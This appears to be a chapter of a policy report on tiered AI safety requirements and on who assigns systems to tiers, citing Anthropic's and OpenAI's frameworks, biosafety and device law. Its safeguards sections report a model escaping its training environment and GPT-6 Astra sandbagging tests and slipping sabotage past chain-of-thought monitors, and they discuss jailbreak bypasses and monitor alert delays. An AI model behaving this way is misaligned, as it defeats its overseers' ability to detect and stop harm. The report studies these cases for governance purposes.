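Once a scheme has boundaries between tiers, it must specify what developers have to do in each one. Suppose one aim of a tier is to keep criminals from stealing a model's weights. The rules could list the controls that a developer must install, such as hardware keys for all staff and approval from two people for any use of the weights. They could instead set a required result, such as preventing theft by a criminal gang with $1 million and six months, and leave the method to the developer. Or they could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

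### Lists, results and arguments

A fixed list of controls lets a developer work out in advance what compliance will cost. An inspector can quickly check for two-person approval, and a court can find that a control was missing without deciding how dangerous the model was. But a single route that the list doesn't cover can be enough for a thief. In October 2024, Anthropic's planned security controls for ASL-3 came under 17 headings and included fake model weights to expose intruders and sweeps of its offices for listening devices. The company didn't present them as complete.

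Lists also make small lapses look as bad as large ones. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the 2023 policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, which testers use to draw out a model's full abilities. The missed deadline was easier to prove, but the extra days had improved the tests. Poor elicitation can hide a dangerous capability, although Anthropic thought that unlikely in this case.

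If the rule sets a result, the developer can look for cheaper or better methods. But the inspector has to stage attacks to check it, and a court may have to choose between expert witnesses. Even a clear measurement can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra, released that September, using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, so nobody can work out the risk from the refusal rate alone.

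A safety case suits a developer whose system or safeguards are too new to be covered by any list. It shows an inspector which step of the reasoning to challenge. A court could punish a developer for submitting no argument or for lying in one, but would struggle to decide whether an honest argument was good enough.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this structure. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support this claim, though each establishes at most "unlikely" by itself: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

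Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment was 10 percent before anyone looked, and each line of evidence divides the odds by three. Four independent lines would bring the chance down to about 0.1 percent. But if all four depend on one assumption, such as that models don't behave better when they notice a test, together they may be little stronger than a single line, which would only bring the chance down to about 3.6 percent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may notice tests more often than it believes. An inspector reading a safety case should look first for shared assumptions like this one.

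### The World Health Organization's manual

Biosafety has already moved away from fixed lists. Earlier editions of the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* relied on the four biosafety levels, and many laboratories chose a level based on the microbe's risk group without assessing the work itself.

The fourth edition, from 2020, starts from a risk assessment instead. Every laboratory follows core requirements, such as good technique, staff training and safe waste disposal. If the assessment shows these are not enough, the laboratory adds heightened control measures that fit the danger, for example a safety cabinet for a step that creates spray. Maximum containment measures, which resemble BSL-4, are for the most dangerous work.

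Cost was another reason for the change. A high-containment building is expensive to run, and a laboratory that builds one to match a list may be unable to maintain it. WHO wanted countries to be able to afford precautions that matched the actual risk.

The WHO biosafety manual still has a list of required safeguards, because its core requirements apply to every laboratory, and the US manual has kept its four biosafety levels. A biosafety officer judging a procedure can draw on decades of accident reports, while someone assessing a new AI model has a much shorter record. That is a reason for AI schemes to keep more of the list than WHO did.

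### What Anthropic's safety levels used to require

Anthropic made a similar change in less than three years. Its 2023 policy listed controls for ASL-2 and ASL-3, and used "ASL" for both models and safeguards. It even set the amount of compute for elicitation at 1 percent.

In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote the ASL-3 requirements as results to achieve and limited the term "ASL" to safeguards. It also stopped naming the tests in advance, because the best ones were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Staff would instead have to argue that a model was far enough below each boundary.

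A developer can also reword the result its safeguards must achieve. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its security had to stop from stealing a model. The policy had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. The reasoning is plausible, but a developer that can redefine the attacker just before a deadline has a lot of control over whether it passes.

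In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the requirements for future models with arguments that developers should make convincingly. For each capability threshold, the policy describes the argument and which attackers it should cover. For example, the developer of a model that could help novices make known biological weapons should argue that neither use of its products nor theft of the model's weights would make small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic now uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only as names for safeguards it already has in place.

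Anthropic says lists of controls for future capabilities proved "overly rigid" because nobody can yet specify which safeguards models with those capabilities will need. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the levels.

The main objection is that arguments are harder to enforce. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, recalls that the first goal was to make companies hurry. A company that has publicly called a model unsafe to train without certain safeguards has a strong reason to build them. Anthropic says the ASL-3 standard in its old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers. A duty to argue well probably creates less pressure when the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge the argument.

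To keep some of that pressure, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding goals. One was to find jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A nonbinding goal can evidently speed up work, though Anthropic both set this one and judged the result.

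*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't follow. It also warns that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide who must make such arguments and whether they are adequate.

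An outside review of the August report shows how much third parties can already do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version and other unpublished data. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the boundary for automated research. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR thought the public version understated how much progress had sped up. Readers of that version could not have discovered this themselves. METR could publish its disagreement, but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

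OpenAI is also moving towards safety arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

### Misuse, theft and harmful action by the system

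Each tier needs separate safeguards against misuse, theft and harmful action by the system itself, because a safeguard against one may not stop the others. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens is useless once a thief has the weights and can run the model without it. Encrypting the weights won't stop a customer from jailbreaking the model. A model that escapes its test environment during training can do harm before it has any customers.

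Developers can reduce misuse by limiting what a model learns, training it to refuse, screening its conversations and restricting who may use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* groups the industry's safeguards in a similar way. OpenAI combines several of these safeguards for Astra, and initially gives only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity functions. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

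Many developers refer to a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, when protecting model weights from theft. The scale, set out in a 2024 report, grades security measures by the strongest attacker they should stop.

| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
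| SL4 | The most capable state hackers in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same hackers when theft of the weights is a top priority |

Safeguards against the system's own actions have changed most since the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated its abilities. OpenAI now requires new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring checks every token (a word or part of a word), is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 percent to the compute bill.

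By November, OpenAI ran frontier training without an internet connection and automatically stopped a job if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet, 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). When staff order a halt, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. Detecting other kinds of misbehaviour takes longer than stopping the model. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 actions in the 30 minutes before an alert and only three or four more after the order to stop.

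Astra also shows how a safeguard can stay on a tier's list while the protection it provides declines. One layer of monitoring reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol but was better at controlling what its reasoning revealed. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being noticed, and it got some acts of sabotage past them. A rule that only required chain-of-thought monitoring would treat both models as equally protected. A better rule would require the monitor to catch a set share of planted sabotage.

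### Current pairings of capability and safeguard

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found measures to protect model weights in 11 developers' policies and safeguards for deployed models in 12. The table compares three of the largest developers. Anthropic's entries are its own plans from version 3.4 of its policy, dated July 2026, which it still listed as current on December 2. Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

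OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels. At "High", safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk before release, and at "Critical" they must do so during development as well. The framework leaves the details to be decided case by case, so the table shows what OpenAI did for Astra, its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

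| Developer and capability | Against misuse | Against theft | Against the system's own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 classifiers, checks on users who get exemptions, bug bounties | ASL-3 security controls | None specific to this boundary |
| Anthropic: replacing scarce experts in making novel weapons | At least ASL-3 strength, covering more uses | At least ASL-3 strength | None specific to this boundary |
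| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | None specific to this boundary | None specific to this boundary | Reports on capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
| Anthropic: automated research | In-house testers who find more jailbreaks than the bug bounty does | Research into unusually strong security | Central logs that AI searches for threats, and tests for misalignment |
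| OpenAI: Critical cyber capability (Astra) | Refusals, classifiers, limited access to advanced functions | Stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model | Alignment tests before internal use, monitoring that can stop a task |
| Google DeepMind: serious help with biological or cyber attacks | Safeguards, with a safety case before release | About SL2 | None specific to this boundary |
| Google DeepMind: accelerating or automating AI research | A safety case before release or large-scale internal use | About SL3 for accelerating, SL4 for automating | Automated monitoring of written reasoning, as a first step |

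Anthropic's plan for misaligned systems is the weakest entry, because it consists mostly of a promise to report. The company monitors and restricts its models internally, but this part of the policy does not commit it to any particular strength of monitoring. Google DeepMind gives an inspector the clearest standard for protection against theft, but SL2 is a low standard for a model that could help with biological weapons, because a criminal syndicate might well want to steal such a model.

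### What one company cannot do alone

Anthropic's policy also recommends measures for the whole industry that the company does not promise to adopt alone. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for itself, but recommends that the industry have security that would stop even well-resourced attackers, probably around SL4. For automated research, it recommends that developers be able to withstand attackers backed by leading states, as well as malicious insiders as senior as the chief executive.

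Anthropic's reason for the split is competition. It argues that if one developer paused to build these defences while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protection would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its influence. Some of Anthropic's other promises depend on what competitors do.

Competition may deter a company from paying for SL4, but even a willing company would fall short of SL5. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. A company can hire guards and encrypt its weights, but it can't collect intelligence on foreign hackers or vet its staff as a security service could.

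Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers that follow a credible common safety regime would not have to treat one another as potential thieves. If every country with strong hackers joined the regime, developers would need less security, because a stolen model would no longer be likely to end up with a developer that ignored the rules.

The split fairly describes what one company can achieve, but it leaves the public with the weaker column. Zinner reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its boundary for automated research, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Its own plans for that boundary do not include a pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company nevertheless stopped the general release of new advanced models at the end of the month so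 that safety and security could keep up. Because its plans did not require this pause, the company can also choose to resume releases.

### A sample set of tiers

A public scheme could use all three forms of requirement. As in WHO's manual, every tier would share a short core list, here covering record-keeping, incident reports and a named person in charge. Tier 2 would add more controls that an inspector can check. Tier 3 would add requirements on results, such as how long skilled attackers need to get past the safeguards. Tier 4 would also require a safety case, because nobody can write a complete list of controls for its systems.

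| Tier | Testing | Outside review | Access | Monitoring | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No dangerous capability, and mistakes are minor or easy to undo | Standard tests by the developer | Spot checks | Anyone, including public weights | Complaints and incident reports | The regulator can order withdrawal after harm |
| 2. Mistakes could seriously injure individuals | Tests of the declared use, including whether human approval works | Yearly audit of controls and a sample of results | Customers who accept limits on use | Logs and planted errors | The operator can switch it off at once, and the regulator can suspend it |
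| 3. Could help a small group cause mass harm | Attacks by skilled testers, with safeguards on and off | Outside testers repeat the main tests before release | No public weights, identity checks for risky functions, at least SL3 | Live screening of use, with automatic blocking | The regulator can refuse release |
| 4. Could help well-resourced attackers cause a catastrophe, break into well-protected systems alone or automate AI research | Tier 3 tests from early in training, plus tests for sabotage and concealment | Resident evaluators examine the safety case before training continues and before each wider use | Approved users only, SL4 with government help | All training and internal use, with planted sabotage to measure detection | The regulator can halt training, and a breach of containment triggers an automatic stop |

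High autonomy could put a system in Tier 2 or above even if its capability is modest. A system whose mistakes call for Tier 2 and whose potential for misuse calls for Tier 3 would have to meet both sets of requirements.

Some AI developers are starting to use resident evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in November 2026 with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic, which he heads, has also begun working with embedded evaluators. He wants the law to require them.

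The sample differs from the companies' own policies mainly in the last column. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a risk report, but its executives can approve a release before the comments arrive. In Tier 4, the developer would have to wait for the evaluators' findings, as a scientist waits for a biosafety committee.

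Waiting would be expensive, and so would monitoring if it added 20 percent to the cost of compute, as OpenAI's does. These costs would be bearable for a handful of models but wasteful for hundreds, so Tier 4 has to stay small. The stop controls also need unannounced drills. Each drill would start with a planted breach and end when every copy of the model had stopped, so the recorded time would include how long people took to notice the breach.

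## Assigning a system to a tier and settling disputes

Before these requirements can apply, someone has to assign the system to a tier. The developer is the natural party to propose one, because it has the test results and knows the system best. But it also pays for the safeguards, so someone else should make the final decision in the upper tiers, where a mistake could do the most harm.

### From proposal to appeal

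A developer proposing a tier should describe the tests it ran, how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, the tools and permissions the system will have, and any results that point to a higher tier. The developer should also explain why the system does not belong in the next tier up, because a reviewer can check an argument about one boundary much faster than a general account of the system's safety.

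When test results are inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The model goes in the higher tier if the developer has to show that it is below the boundary, and in the lower tier if the regulator has to show that it is above. A scheme therefore needs to assign the burden before testing starts, when nobody knows whom it will favour.

US device law assigns the burden of proof differently at different stages. The maker of a new type of device has to show that it doesn't belong in Class III, but if the maker denies that its product is a device, the FDA has to show that it is. AI schemes could divide the burden similarly. The developer would bear it once a model had crossed the compute filter or done well on a quick test for a dangerous ability. The regulator would bear it for systems with no such warning sign, and for withdrawing a system that people already relied on.

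Whoever assigns the tier should meet a deadline and give written reasons, so that a developer that disagrees can challenge specific points. An appeal should go to people who took no part in the first decision. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, for example, if a manufacturer and its notified body disagree about a device's class, the national authority decides. The higher tier's safeguards should stay in place during an appeal, because otherwise a developer could appeal just to get a few months under lighter rules.

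### Five possible deciders

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Fast, cheap and well informed | Saves money by choosing a lower tier | Low tiers, with spot checks |
| An outside certifier | Adds a technical check without a large public agency | Usually depends on fees from the developers it checks | Middle tiers |
| A regulator | Can bind every developer to the same reading of the rules | Slow, and short of specialists | High tiers |
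| An expert panel | Can weigh new or conflicting evidence | Hard to assemble quickly, and many experts have ties to the industry | Appeals and new kinds of danger |
| A local committee | Sees how people actually use the system | Belongs to the institution it oversees | Deployments inside one organisation |

Local committees can reach different decisions about the same hazard, as UCLA and Mount Sinai did about animal studies with SARS-CoV-2. Such differences are reasonable when committees assess a deployment, because one hospital may have pharmacists who check every prescription an AI writes and another may not. The underlying model has the same abilities in both hospitals, so a national body should rate the model.

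### The Whoop band: medical device or wellness product?

In 2025, the fitness band maker Whoop was selling a feature called Blood Pressure Insights without FDA authorisation. The feature gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure, and the company considered it a wellness product. US law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if its purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

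The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) rejected this reading on July 14. It argued mainly that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of disclaimers. Under FDA rules, both a product's design and the seller's statements can be evidence of its intended use. The agency pointed to a gauge with green, yellow and orange zones, the phrase "medical-grade" on Whoop's website, and people already using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It had also cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention hypertension.

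The FDA added that the feature was not low-risk. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then dismiss a high reading at the doctor's office as nerves and go without treatment. The agency gave Whoop 15 business days to reply and warned of possible seizure, injunction and fines. In August, Whoop said it would not disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

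The FDA's argument about risk was stronger than its argument about intended use. Doctors also use heart rate and weight in diagnosis, so if every measurement with a diagnostic use made a product a device, the exclusion for wellness software would cover little.

The agency changed its position in January 2026. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure can now count as wellness products if they are intended strictly for wellness and meet other conditions. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), these products must not guide medical treatment or replace an authorised device, and they must not mimic the values that clinicians use unless the maker has validated those values.

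After Whoop modified the feature and its labelling, the FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) ended the dispute on June 17. The agency said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version, but it did not concede that Whoop had been right. Under the revised guidance, the FDA does not examine whether low-risk wellness products are legally devices, so the original question was still unanswered after 11 months. Other companies gained a list of conditions to follow, which is probably more useful to them than a ruling on one wristband would have been.

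The FDA's approach to evidence supports rating AI agents by what they can do, whatever their developers call them.

### Article 6(3): when a listed use is not high-risk

The EU AI Act leaves the first decision to the provider. Listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring are high-risk by default, but Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that its own system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

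- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

A system for a listed use that profiles people is always high-risk.

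Some hiring software is easy to classify. Software that files applications by job title performs a narrow procedural task, and software that scores candidates on their likely performance profiles them. Software that summarises each CV for a recruiter is harder to classify. Its provider can argue that it only prepares for the recruiter's assessment. A regulator could answer that leaving a qualification out of a summary may determine who gets an interview, and that summarising someone's strengths as an employee is a form of profiling. Both readings are plausible, and which one is right may depend on whether recruiters still open the original CVs.

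The provider must document its assessment before selling the system and show it to the national authority on request. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. The authority can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. The stricter tier is thus the default, but the provider can start selling the system under its own assessment without anyone else's agreement.

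In 2023, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It found that 18 percent were high-risk and 42 percent were not, but it could not classify the other 40 percent. Many of the unclear cases involved critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement or product safety. The study came before the final text of Article 6(3), so it does not measure how well the exemption resolves the doubt that the draft list created.

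The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, by February 2, 2026. The Commission missed that deadline. So far, for a product like the CV summariser, the provider's own interpretation of the Act stands unless an authority challenges it.

### Biological capability: neither low nor high

The first two disputes were mainly about what the rules meant, whereas the difficulty with biological weapons is the evidence. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them is not enough to argue strongly that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous.

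A sceptic can argue that the quick tests measure knowledge, while making a weapon also takes practical skill that a chatbot can't easily teach. Others can reply that knowledge used to be one of the obstacles, and that nobody should wait for an attack to learn how much the other obstacles matter. The evidence so far is consistent with both views.

Anthropic chose the higher tier when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, activating ASL-3 safeguards although it had not determined that the model had crossed the boundary. It had ruled this out for earlier models but said it could no longer do so. OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology in July 2025, while saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary "High" rating for cybersecurity.

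In all three cases, the developer took on the burden of proving that a lower tier was enough, and accepted the higher tier when it could not. Anthropic says that implementing ASL-3 did not put an unreasonable strain on its operations, but that higher levels might.

Anthropic's uncertainty also weakened its public case. The company had hoped that reaching a boundary would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could only say that its model might be dangerous, which is much less persuasive than showing that it is.

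### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided a close case the other way, judging that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the boundary for automating AI research. If it had, the policy of the time would also have required the company to identify the most immediate risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

On one reading, the company followed its rules. It looked at the evidence, made a judgement and admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. On a stricter reading, a developer that can barely rule out a danger hasn't met its burden of proof, so the model belonged in the higher tier, as Opus 4 had in biology. The company also made the decision itself, although the higher tier would have meant more work for it, and outsiders can't repeat a subjective judgement the way they can repeat a test.

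Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the lower tier, but this made less difference in practice because Anthropic did much of the work that the higher tier would have required. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its decision, explaining that it did not want to rely only on the subjective assessments.

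That was a sensible way to handle a close call, since a report is a much smaller burden than a delayed release. But it relied on a voluntary promise. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, and by November it had determined that it had met a reworded version of the boundary. The later decision was about newer models and a different test, so it doesn't prove the February decision wrong.

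### Executive Order 14409 and "covered frontier models"

The US government has its own procedure for deciding which models need extra scrutiny, but most of it is secret. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a category called "covered frontier models", based on a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. The definition does not include other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

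The order directed the Treasury, the defence department (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a classified way of measuring that ability and to set the threshold. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to the threshold, to the status of each model or to both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, which would mean that the same official sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

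Formally, the scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court and provides no appeal for a developer that thinks its model is in the wrong category.

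The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. Outsiders still can't check whether the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework on August 1 but showed it only to selected companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, but it was still secret on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a senior NSA official wants access to "all" AI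 models, but that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government worries about. Those reasons don't apply to a general description of the boundary, the deadline for a decision or how to contest it.

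#### The Fable 5 shutdown

The government had already restricted models outside the voluntary scheme. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from the widely available Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

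The government acted after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The two sides were using different baselines, since a model can be dangerous in itself yet add little danger when similar models already exist. Because the government had not published a boundary, nobody could say which baseline counted. The dispute ended on July 1, after private negotiations in which Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

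The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank and a strong critic of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this episode made the new framework voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the shutdown began, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the broad launch had to wait for official approval in July. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to letting a president make such decisions without public standards or court review.

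#### Separating the roles

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

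This would add a second technical opinion and probably catch some errors. But the defence department would choose and pay the assessors, and the NSA, whose work they would be checking, is part of that department. The assessors would therefore be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

The Atlantic Council would further separate evaluation from enforcement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST that already tests models under agreements with developers, would evaluate them. The Commerce Department's export control bureau could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from the centre. This is the better design, because the enforcers would need evidence from a separate body. But the centre is not ready for the job. In July it was short of money and had no confirmed director. Companies might also stop volunteering information that could lead to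 a restriction, so the Atlantic Council wants review thresholds that don't depend on what companies disclose.

The Atlantic Council proposes that, in an emergency, the government make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a widely used model. The government would send the finding to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the 19-day Fable shutdown, but the written finding would have given Anthropic something to appeal against. The requirement that harm be "ongoing" goes too far, because a regulator that learns a model can shut down power stations shouldn't have to wait until someone uses it to do so.

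### Deciding under doubt

The simplest rule would be to choose the higher tier whenever the evidence is unclear. This is often right for a single system, because missing a serious danger is usually much worse than a false alarm, as the calculation with uncertain test scores showed. But it is expensive to do this in every doubtful case.

The table compares three ways to handle the unclear cases, using rough estimates based on the appliedAI figures. The institute classified 18 percent of all systems as clearly high-risk, which is 30 percent of those it could classify. If the same share of the unclear systems is high-risk, they add another 12 percent of all systems, bringing the true total to 30 percent. The third option assumes that a closer look correctly settles half of the unclear cases and that the rest go into the higher tier.

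| Rule for unclear cases | Share of all systems in the higher tier | Wrongly in the higher tier | High-risk systems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the lower tier | 18% | None | 12% |
| Always choose the higher tier | 58% | 28% | None |
| Look again, then choose the higher tier | 44% | 14% | None |

If the number of reviewers stays the same, always choosing the higher tier for unclear systems gives each high-risk system only about half the attention it would get under perfect classification. Taking a second look at the unclear systems recovers some of that attention. The exact shares are not very reliable, because the unclear systems may differ from the clear ones, but the second look is worthwhile as long as it takes less reviewer time than the full review it avoids.

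When doubt remains, the extra safeguards should address the danger in question. If nobody can tell whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen, its developer should screen conversations about pathogens and protect the weights, but that doubt is no reason to stop the model from writing code. Narrow precautions also make the higher tier less burdensome, so developers have less reason to fight the decision.

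The acceptable level of doubt should also depend on whether the decision can be undone. A developer can start by offering a hosted model to a few hundred customers and add more as evidence comes in. But it cannot take back published weights, so it should not release them while a question about mass harm is unresolved.

The regulator should mark a precautionary rating as provisional, set a realistic review date, and describe the evidence that could settle the question. Otherwise the public can't tell a proven danger from a suspected one, and nobody is responsible for finding out which it is. If a laboratory trial takes a year and new models appear every few months, the regulator will need to decide on partial results, and the trial should test the kind of help that several generations of models are likely to give.

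Some decisions will still rest on judgement, as the one about Opus 4.6 did. The regulator should then ask several qualified reviewers with no stake in the result to answer separately before they discuss the case, and it should publish how much their answers differed. If five out of six reviewers think a model is below the boundary, the dissenter's reasons show what to test next. If they split evenly, the developer hasn't met its burden of proof.

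Precaution is hardest to apply when the higher tier requires something no company can do, such as stopping a determined attack by a leading state. Putting a model whose tier is uncertain there amounts to banning it. A ban may be right if the possible harm is severe enough, but a tester with an ambiguous result shouldn't impose one by default. Officials who have to defend the decision in public should make it, and a court should be able to review how they reached it.

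## Preventing and detecting classification gaming

Classification gaming means changing a product, its description or its tests to get a lower tier without lowering the risk. A developer that loses a dispute over its tier may have misread the rules without trying to game them.

The clinic's AI sends prescriptions for asthma patients. If its seller arranges for a pharmacist to check each prescription before the patient gets the medicine, the risk falls and a lower tier may be fair. Merely calling the prescriptions "suggestions" while the software still sends them straight to the pharmacy is gaming. A seller that explains exactly what the software does and then argues for the lower tier is disagreeing honestly, even if the argument is weak. Regulators can rarely prove what a developer intended, but they can more easily check whether a change lowered the risk and whether the developer disclosed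 the facts that pointed to a higher tier.

### How medical devices drift along a chain of predicates

Under the 510(k) route, each cleared device can become the predicate for the next. At first, every chain of predicates had to lead back to a device that was on the market before the 1976 law. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) explains that Congress dropped that requirement in 1990, so makers can now cite a recent device and ignore the earlier devices in its chain.

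A new device must be at least as safe and effective as its predicate, but tests miss small differences. Suppose the first device in a chain of predicates causes complications in 2 percent of patients, and reviewers can't detect a relative increase of 10 percent. If each new device raises the rate by that much, the rate after ten steps is 2 × 1.1^10, or about 5.2 percent. Each comparison would look acceptable, and nobody would have to compare the last device with the first.

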